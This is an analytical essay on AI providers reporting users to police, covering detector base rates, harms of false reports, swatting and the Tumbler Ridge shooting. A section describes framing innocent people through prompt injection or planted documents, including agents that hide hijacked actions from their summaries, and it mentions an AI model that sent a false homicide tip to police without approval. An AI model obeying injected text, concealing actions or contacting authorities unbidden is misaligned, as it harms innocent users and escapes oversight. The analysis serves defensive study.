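Michael Van Hise, a New Jersey mechanic, was one of Valle's three supposedly serious correspondents. A jury later convicted him and Christopher Asch, a retired school librarian, in a separate kidnapping conspiracy. Associated Press' *Two Convicted in NYC Kidnap-Rape-Killing Case* (2014) reported that both men said they had only been role-playing. Asch, like Valle, had looked up ways to make a victim unconscious. The same appeal court upheld Asch's conviction in *United States of America v. Robert Christopher Asch* (FindLaw).

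The difference was what Asch had done. He used his real name, spoke to an accomplice by phone, crossed state lines to meet Van Hise and looked at places to leave a body. He later watched a woman he meant to kidnap, who was an undercover agent. According to *Former High School Librarian Sentenced To 15 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he bought a Taser at a gun show and gave another undercover agent a bag containing a ski mask and hypodermic needles. If Asch and Valle had told a chatbot only about their fantasies and searches, its provider would have had little basis for telling them apart.

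### What researchers test instead

A direct test of an AI would need chats from many people who later carried out attacks. Such people are rare, so researchers usually measure something easier.

One approach is to look for threatening language. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) tested three open models, Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2, on this task and found only a few earlier studies of it. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) labelled posts as violent or not. It counted a death threat as violent even if the person who wrote it could never carry it out, and left out factual reports of shootings. A model that learned these labels perfectly would find people who make threats, but it would not flag the concert-hall user, whether or not he was plotting an attack.

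The definition of a threat can also change the results a lot. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), a speech tagger marked 715 lines, mostly film dialogue, as threats when the definition included giving orders. The number fell to 129 when the definition was limited to threats of violence.

Other work looks at the author instead of the message. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (2026) presents software that estimates from a text how strongly its author feels at one with a group, and recommends it for assessing the risk of violence. The software might help identify threats, but many soldiers and football fans would presumably score highly too. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) had models answer a questionnaire about violent situations as people from different demographic groups. The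 answers varied significantly with the group and sometimes contradicted criminologists' findings. A provider should therefore check whether its detector scores the same angry sentence differently depending on who seems to have written it.

Studies of long conversations are mostly about detecting users who try to get forbidden information out of the model. *TRACE* (2026) grades each conversation as a whole. The grades include "sensitive but benign", heading toward harm without yet crossing the line, and a disguised request for harmful content. The concert-hall questions would get one of the first two grades. So a novelist who tricks a chatbot into describing a bomb would get a worse grade than someone planning an attack who asks only about opening hours.

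Over-refusal benchmarks test for the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) gave 14 models requests that look harmful but aren't. It compared how they replied when given the request alone, when given the request with its full purpose, and in longer conversations where a simulated user did or didn't explain the purpose. This is a good way to test whether explanations change models' replies, but because all the purposes are harmless, it can't show how often someone with a harmful purpose would give the same explanation.

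### Why a good test score may mean little

Test sets contain far more hostile conversations than a provider would see. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested another detector, first on harmless AI-generated chats and then on logs of real users.

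| Set of conversations or users | Hostile | Other | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* | 5,856 | 8,182 | 42% |
| *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, invented chats | 537 | 183 | 75% |
| *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, real logs | 537 | 2,000 | 21% |
| Earlier example of 1.2 billion users | 1,000 | about 1.2 billion | 0.00008% |

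Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of hostile conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On the first test set, 93 percent of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates, a search for the 1,000 plotters among 1.2 billion users would flag 950 of them and about 60 million innocent people, so only one flag in 63,000 would be correct, even though the detector's accuracy would be 95 percent in both cases. A detector that never flagged anyone would be 58 percent accurate on the test set and more than 99.9999 percent accurate in use.

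A detector that made no mistakes on the 8,182 safe conversations could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 0.04 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, one conversation per user would produce about 440,000 false flags. To show that a detector meets the 0.008 percent rate needed for a precision of 1 percent, researchers would have to run it on about 37,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

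Those conversations would also have to resemble real ones. The invented chats in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* covered subjects like cooking, travel and hobbies, and the detector appeared to perform better on them than on the real logs. A fair test for a provider would have to include conversations with thriller writers, toxicologists, frightened students and people furious with the sheriff.

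## What happens to people who are wrongly reported?

Many people wrongly reported by an AI company will probably never find out, because the police will read the messages, check a database and go no further. Others will have to explain themselves to officers at the door. A few may face a search, a night in a cell or a criminal charge, and agencies may keep information about them even after admitting the mistake.

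A report can be false even when the user wrote something alarming. The Korean man who threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters turned out to be harmless. Unlike him, the concert-hall user hasn't made a threat. A brief search found no public case from 2026 of an AI company reporting someone who hadn't threatened anyone. Such a case could easily stay hidden, since the companies don't publish outcomes and the user may never learn of the report. Successes get more attention. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, credits the report about Darren Zhou with plausibly preventing harm.

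The fullest accounts of mistakes therefore come from older systems, such as school monitoring software and the FBI's fingerprint database.

### Police at the scene

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, 16, was sitting with teammates at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when an AI system that searches camera images for guns flagged him. According to The Baltimore Banner, the alert went out at 7.04 pm, and within two minutes the school system's safety staff had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7.17. That officer called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7.23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

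Allen had been holding a bag of crisps. He recalled that about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the officers handcuffed and searched him. A month later he was in therapy and avoided the benches where it had happened.

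Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position of Allen's hand had set off the alert. The principal had enlarged the image on a phone, which could have hidden the text message cancelling the alert. Human reviewers caught the error almost at once, but fifteen people had already received the alert, and one of them acted on it. An AI company that withdraws a referral would face the same problem if one officer received the withdrawal while another was driving to the user's home.

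A police visit can also end in a death. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, became attached to a character generated by ChatGPT and threatened OpenAI's staff. Police shot him dead during a violent episode, according to OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025). His case isn't an example of a false report, but some people a provider reports could be in a similar state when officers arrive. Van Dort warns in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that police can startle people who have broken no law and that the encounter can then escalate. She thinks expert screening would reduce this risk but not remove it.

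### A search the suspect never sees

In February 2021 a San Francisco father called Mark photographed his toddler's infected genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and the company reported him without telling him. That December he received a letter from the police about the investigation, with copies of the search warrants. An investigator had asked for everything in his Google account, including his searches, messages and location history, according to a New York Times passage reproduced in Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

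The police found that Mark had committed no crime. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Google refused to restore his account even after he sent the company their finding. Google employees had also looked through his other photographs of family and friends. A father in Houston had the same experience within a day of Mark, and the police cleared him too. Both men lost their email and photographs, and one of them lost his phone service.

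EFF adds that police searching for evidence of one crime can find evidence of another, such as drug use, that they had no reason to suspect. This risk would be considerable for a chatbot user. The man who asked about the concert hall might also have written to the chatbot about his health, his marriage or his immigration status.

Companies have wrongly reported other users besides these two fathers. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported over abuse images. It found that 75 percent of the users had no malicious purpose, and they had often shared an image out of outrage or as a bad joke. LinkedIn reviewed 75 accounts it had reported in Europe and confirmed abuse material in only 31. Both samples are small, and EFF campaigns against such scanning. But an image is firmer evidence than a question about emergency exits, so reports about suspected plots would probably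 be no more accurate.

### Arrest over a joke

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. One of them asked about her plans for later that week, and she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". The chat function they were using was tied to her school email, which the monitoring company Gaggle scanned for the school.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that police arrested the student before the morning was over. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that they could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell and later told her mother, "I thought you hated me." A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Two years later she was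 still terrified of meeting one of the officers.

Anyone who read the preceding messages could see what had prompted the remark. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which left little room to reconsider the remark first. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated it as "a teachable moment". Instead, the authorities responded to a faint possibility as if it were a certainty, much as Cheney had recommended.

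A case involving Snapchat more closely resembles a referral by an AI company. A girl joked about school shootings in a private story, the company's software detected the comment, and the company alerted the FBI. Police arrested her at school within hours.

### Brandon Mayfield

The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the March 2004 terrorist bombings of commuter trains in Madrid, which killed 191 people. Spanish police had found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to other countries. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and produced 20 possible matches, including Mayfield's. Three FBI examiners concluded that the fingerprint was his, and a court-appointed expert later agreed. The fingerprint belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

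The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General explained in 2006 how so many experts were wrong. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, but a search of that many people was quite likely to find somebody with similar prints. A detector that screens a billion chatbot users will likewise find the innocent people who most resemble plotters. The examiners noticed up to ten similar points, then began to "find" others in the blurred parts of the Spanish print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. A reviewer who has decided that a user is dangerous could reread that user's ambiguous messages the same way.

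On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that the prints did not match. Two days later the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The inspector general blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in its own staff.

Agents had meanwhile been following Mayfield and his family, including on trips to the mosque and the children's schools. They secretly searched his home and tapped his phones, according to Judge Paez in *Mayfield v. United States* (2009). They planned to interview him in June, but journalists began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared he would flee or destroy evidence. On 6 May, agents arrested him as a material witness (someone a court can detain because a case needs their testimony) and also took his children's homework.

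Mayfield spent two weeks in jail, at first alone in a cell for up to 22 hours a day. His family knew he was the prime suspect in a crime that carried the death penalty, but they did not know where he was. The court released him only after Spain identified Daoud.

The inspector general found no intentional misconduct by the FBI, so dishonesty by a few agents doesn't explain the case. In 2006 the government paid Mayfield and his family $2 million and issued a formal apology, which the Los Angeles Times' *$2 million, apology settle FBI fingerprint error case* calls unusual. Mayfield still spoke of his "stifling paranoia" about being followed and bugged, according to Willamette Week's *Local Attorney Falsely Linked to '04 Madrid Bombings Settles Suit, Sounds Off*.

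Few false reports would go this far. The FBI was investigating a real massacre and thought its fingerprint match was certain, whereas a reviewer who puts the chance of a plot at one percent is telling the police that the user is almost certainly innocent. But suspicion can grow as it passes from one agency to another. The FBI's affidavit described its talks with the Spanish so ambiguously that the judge apparently believed the Spanish agreed with the FBI about the fingerprint.

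### What remains after clearance

Under the settlement, the government had to return Mayfield's property and destroy the documents from its secret surveillance. But agencies had already made summaries and copies, including notes on private conversations between husband and wife, analyses of the family's bank records and excerpts from confidential client files. Paez agreed that Mayfield was still suffering an injury because the government kept this material. But the appeal court ended his case because the only remedy left to him, a declaration that the surveillance law was unconstitutional, would not have forced anyone to destroy the material.

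The inspector general noted that the mistake had greater consequences because more agencies received information about Mayfield under new intelligence-sharing rules. If Anthropic decided that it had been wrong about someone like the Korean man, it could correct its own records but could not make the FBI or the Korean police correct theirs.

### Who bears the mistakes

Mayfield is a Muslim. The laboratory's examiners didn't know this when they matched the print, and the inspector general concluded that his religion was not why the FBI began to investigate him. But it probably made the mistake harder to correct. By the time the Spanish objected, the examiners knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. One admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about the match if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless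 character from American advertisements.

The dispute over Allen, who is black, is harder to settle. The state inspector general found no bias in the gun detector, which does not use race or gender. But such a detector can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance because its cameras work less well on dark skin. Ruling that out would require comparing false alarm rates across racial groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, which can't be determined by testing the software.

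A small difference in error rates can give a minority a disproportionate share of false flags. Suppose a chatbot's detector wrongly flags 0.2 percent of users in a group that makes up a tenth of all users, and 0.1 percent of everyone else. That group would receive about 18 percent of the false flags. OpenAI has published no error rates for different groups.

### People who stop confiding

A reporting policy can also harm people whom the company never reports. It can have what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people avoid something lawful because they fear being watched. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that it might contact the police about threats to others, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Their anger is weak evidence of a chilling effect, since people can be angry about a policy and carry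 on as before.

A novelist who moves his research to another service loses little. A man who has frightening thoughts about hurting his colleagues loses more if he decides not to tell anyone, because a chatbot might have calmed him or persuaded him to see a doctor. If he switches to a model that runs on his own computer and the thoughts turn into a plan, no provider will see a warning. But some people who stop confiding in a chatbot may talk to a friend instead, which could be better for them.

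School monitoring suggests how people could come to fear being reported for what they write. A student in Lawrence, Kansas, told Lurye that Gaggle's software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state mental health law. Some of those pupils may have been in real danger. But a lawyer who works on the issue said a very high number of children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic, and their classmates may conclude that it is safer to write nothing.

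### Checks that end quietly

Supporters of a low threshold can reply that the cases in the news are the worst ones and that most checks end quickly. The available figures partly support this. Fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts from Baltimore County's gun detector required a call to the police. In Lawrence, school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts, including over 200 about homework. But these figures mostly cover alerts that staff settled themselves, so they are better evidence for human review than for the harmlessness of police visits.

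Some police visits have ended quietly. A few weeks after officers handcuffed Allen, another alert brought police to Parkville High School. They moved the students, searched the building, found no weapon and let activities resume, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

Some false reports may help the person reported. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A user a provider wrongly suspects of planning a massacre may be suicidal, and a patient officer could get him to a doctor.

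### Putting a price on a false report

One can estimate the harm of an average false report by guessing how often each outcome occurs and how bad it is. In the table, a death counts as $9 million of harm, the regulators' figure from the earlier breakeven example.

| Outcome for an innocent person | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Records check or short conversation | 80% × $1,000 | 50% × $5,000 |
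| Search of a home or account | 18% × $10,000 | 35% × $50,000 |
| Arrest or involuntary hospitalisation | 2% × $100,000 | 15% × $500,000 |
| Additional risk of death | 1 in 100,000 × $9 million | 1 in 1,000 × $9 million |
| Average harm | about $4,700 | about $104,000 |

Only two of the numbers in the table have any basis in records, and the rest, including the risk of death, are guesses. The 15 percent is close to the share of Polk County's alerts that led to involuntary hospitalisation, although many of those pupils may have needed help. The $500,000 is somewhat more than the average of $400,000 that the five Mayfields received from their $2 million settlement. Lawyers negotiated that settlement, so it doesn't measure how much the family suffered.

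The chilling effect is even harder to price. In the example with 1.2 billion users, the provider made about 1,200 false reports a year. If its policy led 10,000 troubled people to stop confiding in anyone, and one in 1,000 of them died as a result, those ten deaths would add $75,000 to the cost of each false report and bring the high estimate to about $179,000. At the other extreme, if one false report in 2,000 saved a suicidal person's life, the benefit would cancel nearly all of the low estimate.

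The average harm to an innocent person who is reported therefore plausibly ranges from about $5,000 to $180,000, or roughly a two-thousandth to a fiftieth of a life. If a report about a real plotter saves two lives on average, the expected-cost rule gives a reporting threshold of between 0.03 and 1 percent. The earlier examples used a fiftieth of a life, which is the top of this range, but the average could be higher. If police arrested half of the innocent people a company reported, and each arrest did $500,000 of harm, the arrests alone would bring the average to $250,000.

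In the high estimate, arrests and involuntary hospitalisations account for nearly three-quarters of the direct harm. The harm from a false report therefore depends more on how forcefully the police respond than on the referral. Police forces could replace some of the guesses with data by recording how their visits to innocent people end. It would be much harder to find out how many people kept a dangerous thought to themselves because they feared such a visit.

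## Can an AI be tricked into reporting an innocent person?

An AI system judges a user by what it reads, so anyone who controls what it reads can try to make an innocent person look like a plotter. An angry ex-partner who still knows the victim's password could type alarming messages on the victim's account, or leave an incriminating document in a shared folder where the victim's AI assistant will find it. He could also try *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in an email, webpage or file so that an AI reading it follows them as if they came from its user. If the AI were an agent with access to the victim's email, he could hide an instruction to email the police.

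An AI that ignores every injected instruction may still believe a planted document, such as a forged diary, because the document gives it false information rather than an order.

### Swatting

Hoaxers have tricked the police by telephone for years. In *swatting*, a caller falsely reports a shooting, bomb or hostage-taking so that armed officers rush to a victim's home, school or office. The name comes from the SWAT teams that American police send to such emergencies.

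In December 2017 Casey Viner, of Ohio, was feuding with Shane Gaskill, of Wichita, Kansas, over a *Call of Duty* match with $1.50 at stake. Viner recruited Tyler Barriss, of Los Angeles, to swat Gaskill, but the address was out of date, as Fortune (2019) reported. Barriss told the Wichita police that he had shot his father and was holding other relatives hostage, according to Krebs on Security (2019). Officers surrounded the house of Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old father of two who had nothing to do with the feud. Finch came out to see what was happening, and an officer shot him dead within seconds. The officer later testified that he had not seen a gun, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Fatal Call of Duty swatting incident settles for $5m*.

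Barriss pleaded guilty to making a false report resulting in a death, and to dozens of similar hoaxes that hurt nobody, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His 20-year sentence was believed to be the longest for swatting, Good Morning America reported. Finch's family also wanted the officer charged. Wichita later agreed to pay Finch's two children $5 million, according to Police Magazine (2023).

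Figures on swatting are patchy. A survey published in June 2026 drew 766 responses from people who work in emergency communications. About 14 percent of dispatchers said hoaxers had targeted them using AI tools, according to WRVO's *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers* (2026). This figure doesn't measure the share of calls that involved AI, and a dispatcher who believed an artificial voice was real wouldn't have known to report it.

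Police send help to every call about a life-threatening emergency, even when dispatchers suspect a hoax. APCO, a dispatchers' association, is working on questions too detailed for an AI to answer from public records. In September 2026 the US Departments of Education and Justice advised schools to make sure students are safe before investigating whether a threat is real, according to Education Week's *'Swatting' Disrupts Schools. New Federal Guidance Shows How to Respond* (2026).

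At least eight elected officials in Indiana said they were targets of harassment, including swatting attempts. To make victims harder to find, the legislature then voted unanimously to criminalise posting people's personal details with intent to cause harm, according to WBAA's *Following targeted threats, Indiana lawmakers unite to pass doxxing bill* (2026).

### How a low threshold helps the forger

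Someone trying to get a victim reported by an AI company that acts on one-percent suspicions could make a much weaker claim than a swatter, who has to say that people are in danger right now.

In the example of 1.2 billion users and 1,000 plotters, evidence had to be about 12,000 times as likely to come from a plotter to justify a one percent estimate, and about 1.2 million times as likely to justify 50 percent. The lower threshold lets a forger succeed with evidence about a hundredth as strong. He might need a detailed plan and a photograph of a gun to convince a reviewer that an attack was probable, but only a few questions about locks and crowds to convince her that the chance was one percent.

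Weak evidence is also hard to disprove. An innocent man can show that he never owned the gun in a photograph, but he has almost no way to show that he never wondered about a concert hall's emergency exits.

Raising the threshold for reporting helps only up to a point, because a forger who can write one incriminating message can write ten with little extra effort. Faking evidence outside the account, such as a purchase in a shop, is much harder.

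A report from an AI company may also look more neutral than an anonymous call. A dispatcher knows that a caller could have a grudge, but a detective who receives a company's referral sees an employee with no reason to lie, messages from the suspect's own account, and no sign of anyone with a grudge.

An AI referral can take days to lead to a police visit, so a telephone call still works better for someone who wants armed officers at a victim's door the same night. A referral would better suit someone who wants the police to investigate the victim or keep a file on him.

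### Why the base rate misses this

After human review, the provider in that example wrongly reported about 1,200 people a year, or one innocent user in a million. That rate applies to people nobody is trying to frame. For someone being framed, the risk depends on the forger's skill and could easily be one in two.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to frame someone and half of them succeed. The 500 false reports would reduce the share of reports that concern real plots from 44 percent to about 36 percent. The effect on reports with the strongest evidence could be worse, because a forger can make his evidence as alarming as he likes. In the earlier breakdown, 89 percent of the 900 reports in the strong group were correct. If all 500 forgeries ended up in that group, the figure would fall to 57 percent. The police would probably respond to these reports most forcefully, so the victims would suffer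 more than the average wrongly reported person.

A provider can't discover this problem by testing its detector on ordinary conversations, because nobody in them is trying to fool it. The provider's policy also affects the number of forgeries. If people learn that a few messages are enough to send detectives to someone's home, more of them will try it.

### Decoys

A plotter could also use false alarms to hide a real plot among so many alarming conversations that reviewers miss it. The detector in the example flags about 3,300 users a day, which keeps about 110 reviewers busy. If fake accounts produced another 33,000 flags, the team would need ten extra days to read them, but a plotter may give himself away only hours before he attacks.

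Reviewers could read the most alarming flags first and dismiss near-identical messages from new accounts in bulk, but decoys can also be alarming, and an AI can word each one differently. Repeated hoaxes may also make people careless. School safety consultant Ken Trump warned in Education Week that schools must not become complacent after a hoax, because a later threat may be real.

A low reporting threshold makes decoys more effective because reviewers have to forward even the weak ones to the police, who would then be short of time as well.

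### How well do models resist?

Researchers have tested hidden instructions much more than planted evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, from 0.5 percent of those against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent of those against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

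In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. In one, a fake marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. The summary looked normal to the user. An agent tricked into reporting someone to the police could also conceal the report, and the victim might first learn of it from a detective.

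The competition gave attackers unusual advantages, since they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The security company Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

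In July 2026 Anthropic published results from a newer set of 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors', so outside confirmation would be useful, but it may be hard to get. According to a VentureBeat comparison of the companies' 2026 safety documents, OpenAI gave a single score for resistance to prompt injection and Google gave none.

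No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test of 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one over and over, so a model that resists thousands of them may have learned less than it seems.

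Even a low failure rate could matter if an attacker didn't care who got hurt. In tests, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. If a million agents able to email the police read hidden instructions and failed at that rate, about 2,000 would send a false report. The tests covered harms such as stolen data and unwanted payments, not police reports, so they don't show whether this would happen.

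*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) comes closer to testing planted evidence. In the study, five models wrote industrial documents, such as safety summaries and inspection reports, from material containing malicious insertions. A Claude Sonnet model never obeyed text telling it to override its instructions, but insertions that tried to replace a true fact with a false one worked on it 45 percent of the time. These false corrections always worked on OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that they succeed because they look like ordinary requests.

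The study was small and used invented documents. A forged diary could be even harder to detect, because it needn't contain any instructions and there may be no true version to compare it with. The source of false information can also get lost as the information passes between AI agents. An internal review that Anthropic published found signs that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can relay their claims to users without verifying them.

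It is unclear whether anyone has tricked an AI into making a false report. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, a round-up for the third quarter of 2026, highlights three incidents, none of which is such a case. The false homicide tip that one of Anthropic's models sent during a test is not one either, though it shows that an agent can contact the police without an employee's approval. A successful forgery might never be discovered, because the resulting report would look to the company like any other referral.

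### Defences

A provider can check whether a suspicious message came from the user's usual device and location, and whether it resembles the user's other messages. These checks could expose a stranger with a stolen password, but probably not a flatmate using the victim's own laptop. Swatters already avoid a similar check. Dialling 911 gives the dispatcher a location and a callback number, so most swatters instead call a police station or courthouse, where staff transfer the call.

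Watson and colleagues recommend comparing facts across several sources. For a suspected plot, those sources have to be independent. In the earlier example, a call from the concert-hall user's sister made a plot much more likely. But if someone else typed the questions on his account and also made that call in her name, the call would be no evidence against him. Officers should therefore call her back on a number they found themselves.

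Human review is a good defence against injection because an employee who reads an instruction written for an AI will not follow it. It is much less useful against planted messages because the reviewer sees the same forged words as the software. The reviewer could have the chatbot ask the user to explain the messages, but the forger might answer. If the user were a real plotter, the question could warn him.

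The company can also tell the police what it doesn't know, such as whether the account holder wrote the messages or where a document came from, but this helps only if officers act on that information. April Heinze of NENA, another dispatchers' association, told WRVO that callers who report a life-or-death situation will get a strong response "even if there are indicators that it is a swatting incident". Most AI referrals don't describe an attack already under way, so officers should have more time to consider these doubts.

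Penalties deter only people who expect to get caught. Heinze thinks swatting calls that reach 911 by transfer are impossible to trace, and investigators have linked some school hoaxes to people overseas. Barriss's long sentence didn't end swatting, and the federal guidance says incidents in schools have increased in recent years.

A forger who gets an AI company to make the report may also be harder to charge with false reporting, because he never speaks to the police and the employee who does believes what she tells them. Prosecutors might have to rely on other laws, such as those against computer fraud, which the guidance lists among the federal laws that swatters probably break. Punishing the employee for an honest mistake would discourage companies from passing on real warnings.

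But a forger may leave more traces than a caller. The Korean police found their suspect through his IP address, and similar records might show that someone else was using a victim's account. A document's editing history might show who wrote it. A provider that refers a user to the police should keep these records even if it closes his account, because they may be his only way of proving that he didn't write the material.

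## Does a missed attack show that the threshold was too high?

A missed attack doesn't by itself show that an AI company should have reported the attacker. Any reporting threshold above zero, even a well-chosen one, will miss some plotters. Judging the threshold requires knowing how many other people wrote similar things and hurt nobody. OpenAI has not published that number for the best-known case, the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

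### From the ban to the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge who had been describing scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company decided the case fell short of its threshold, closed the account and did not contact the police.

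Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Most reports say she opened it after the ban. But OpenAI's lawyers describe an account that averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If those figures cover only the second account, she was already using it before the June ban, and OpenAI closed one of her accounts but left the other open.

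On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children and an educator before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia says 27 people were wounded.

Before the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had visited the family home several times over concerns about her mental health and had detained her for assessment more than once, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also taken guns from the home a couple of years earlier, but returned them after a successful court petition. They had never seized the two guns they believe she used, and in the days after the attack they didn't know where the main one had come from.

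Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### What is still in dispute

OpenAI accepts that it flagged, reviewed and closed the account without calling the police, but it disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made that decision, and no court has tested either version. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two reviewers thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Survivors who sued in September also claim that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead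 of safety* (Bond, 2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part.

What she discussed with ChatGPT is also uncertain. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on chat material and on sources, some of them anonymous. It reports that she repeatedly got help with guns and gun parts, discussed explosives and suicide, and had the chatbot write fantasies about mass shootings. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) points out that an earlier Mother Jones article, which said ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, did not disclose its sources.

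OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Mother Jones reports that she talked to ChatGPT about schools and shopping malls. Both can be true if she never named her own school.

Someone else may have known about the plan. In October the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, of Washington state, for conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors allege that Bryant gave Van Rootselaar advice and money during the six months before the attack and that the two talked every day on Discord, a messaging platform. Bryant has pleaded not guilty.

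### Would a report have stopped her?

British Columbia claims in its own lawsuit that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The best reason to believe this is that an officer could have combined the shooter's messages about gun violence with what the police already knew about her mental health and the guns in the house.

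A report in June 2025 would have reached the police eight months before the attack, and about two months before Bryant allegedly began to help. Officers might have found a troubled teenager with no plan. They could have removed any guns they found, but a court had returned guns seized earlier, and she would have had months to get another. This case gives little reason to change the earlier assumption that a report stops one real attack in four.

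If Mother Jones is right, she gave ChatGPT much more specific signs of preparation in the autumn and winter, and OpenAI missed them because it had not recognised her as a banned user. If reviewers had seen those messages, they might have called the police even under the old criteria. The attack is therefore at least as much evidence of weak detection as of a high threshold. If OpenAI had lowered the threshold and changed nothing else, it would have had only one chance to report her, in June.

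### Judging a decision after the disaster

People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four possible results was. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while students who were told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students who were told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 percent on average, compared with 21 percent among those who didn't know the result. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and they still rated it as too likely.

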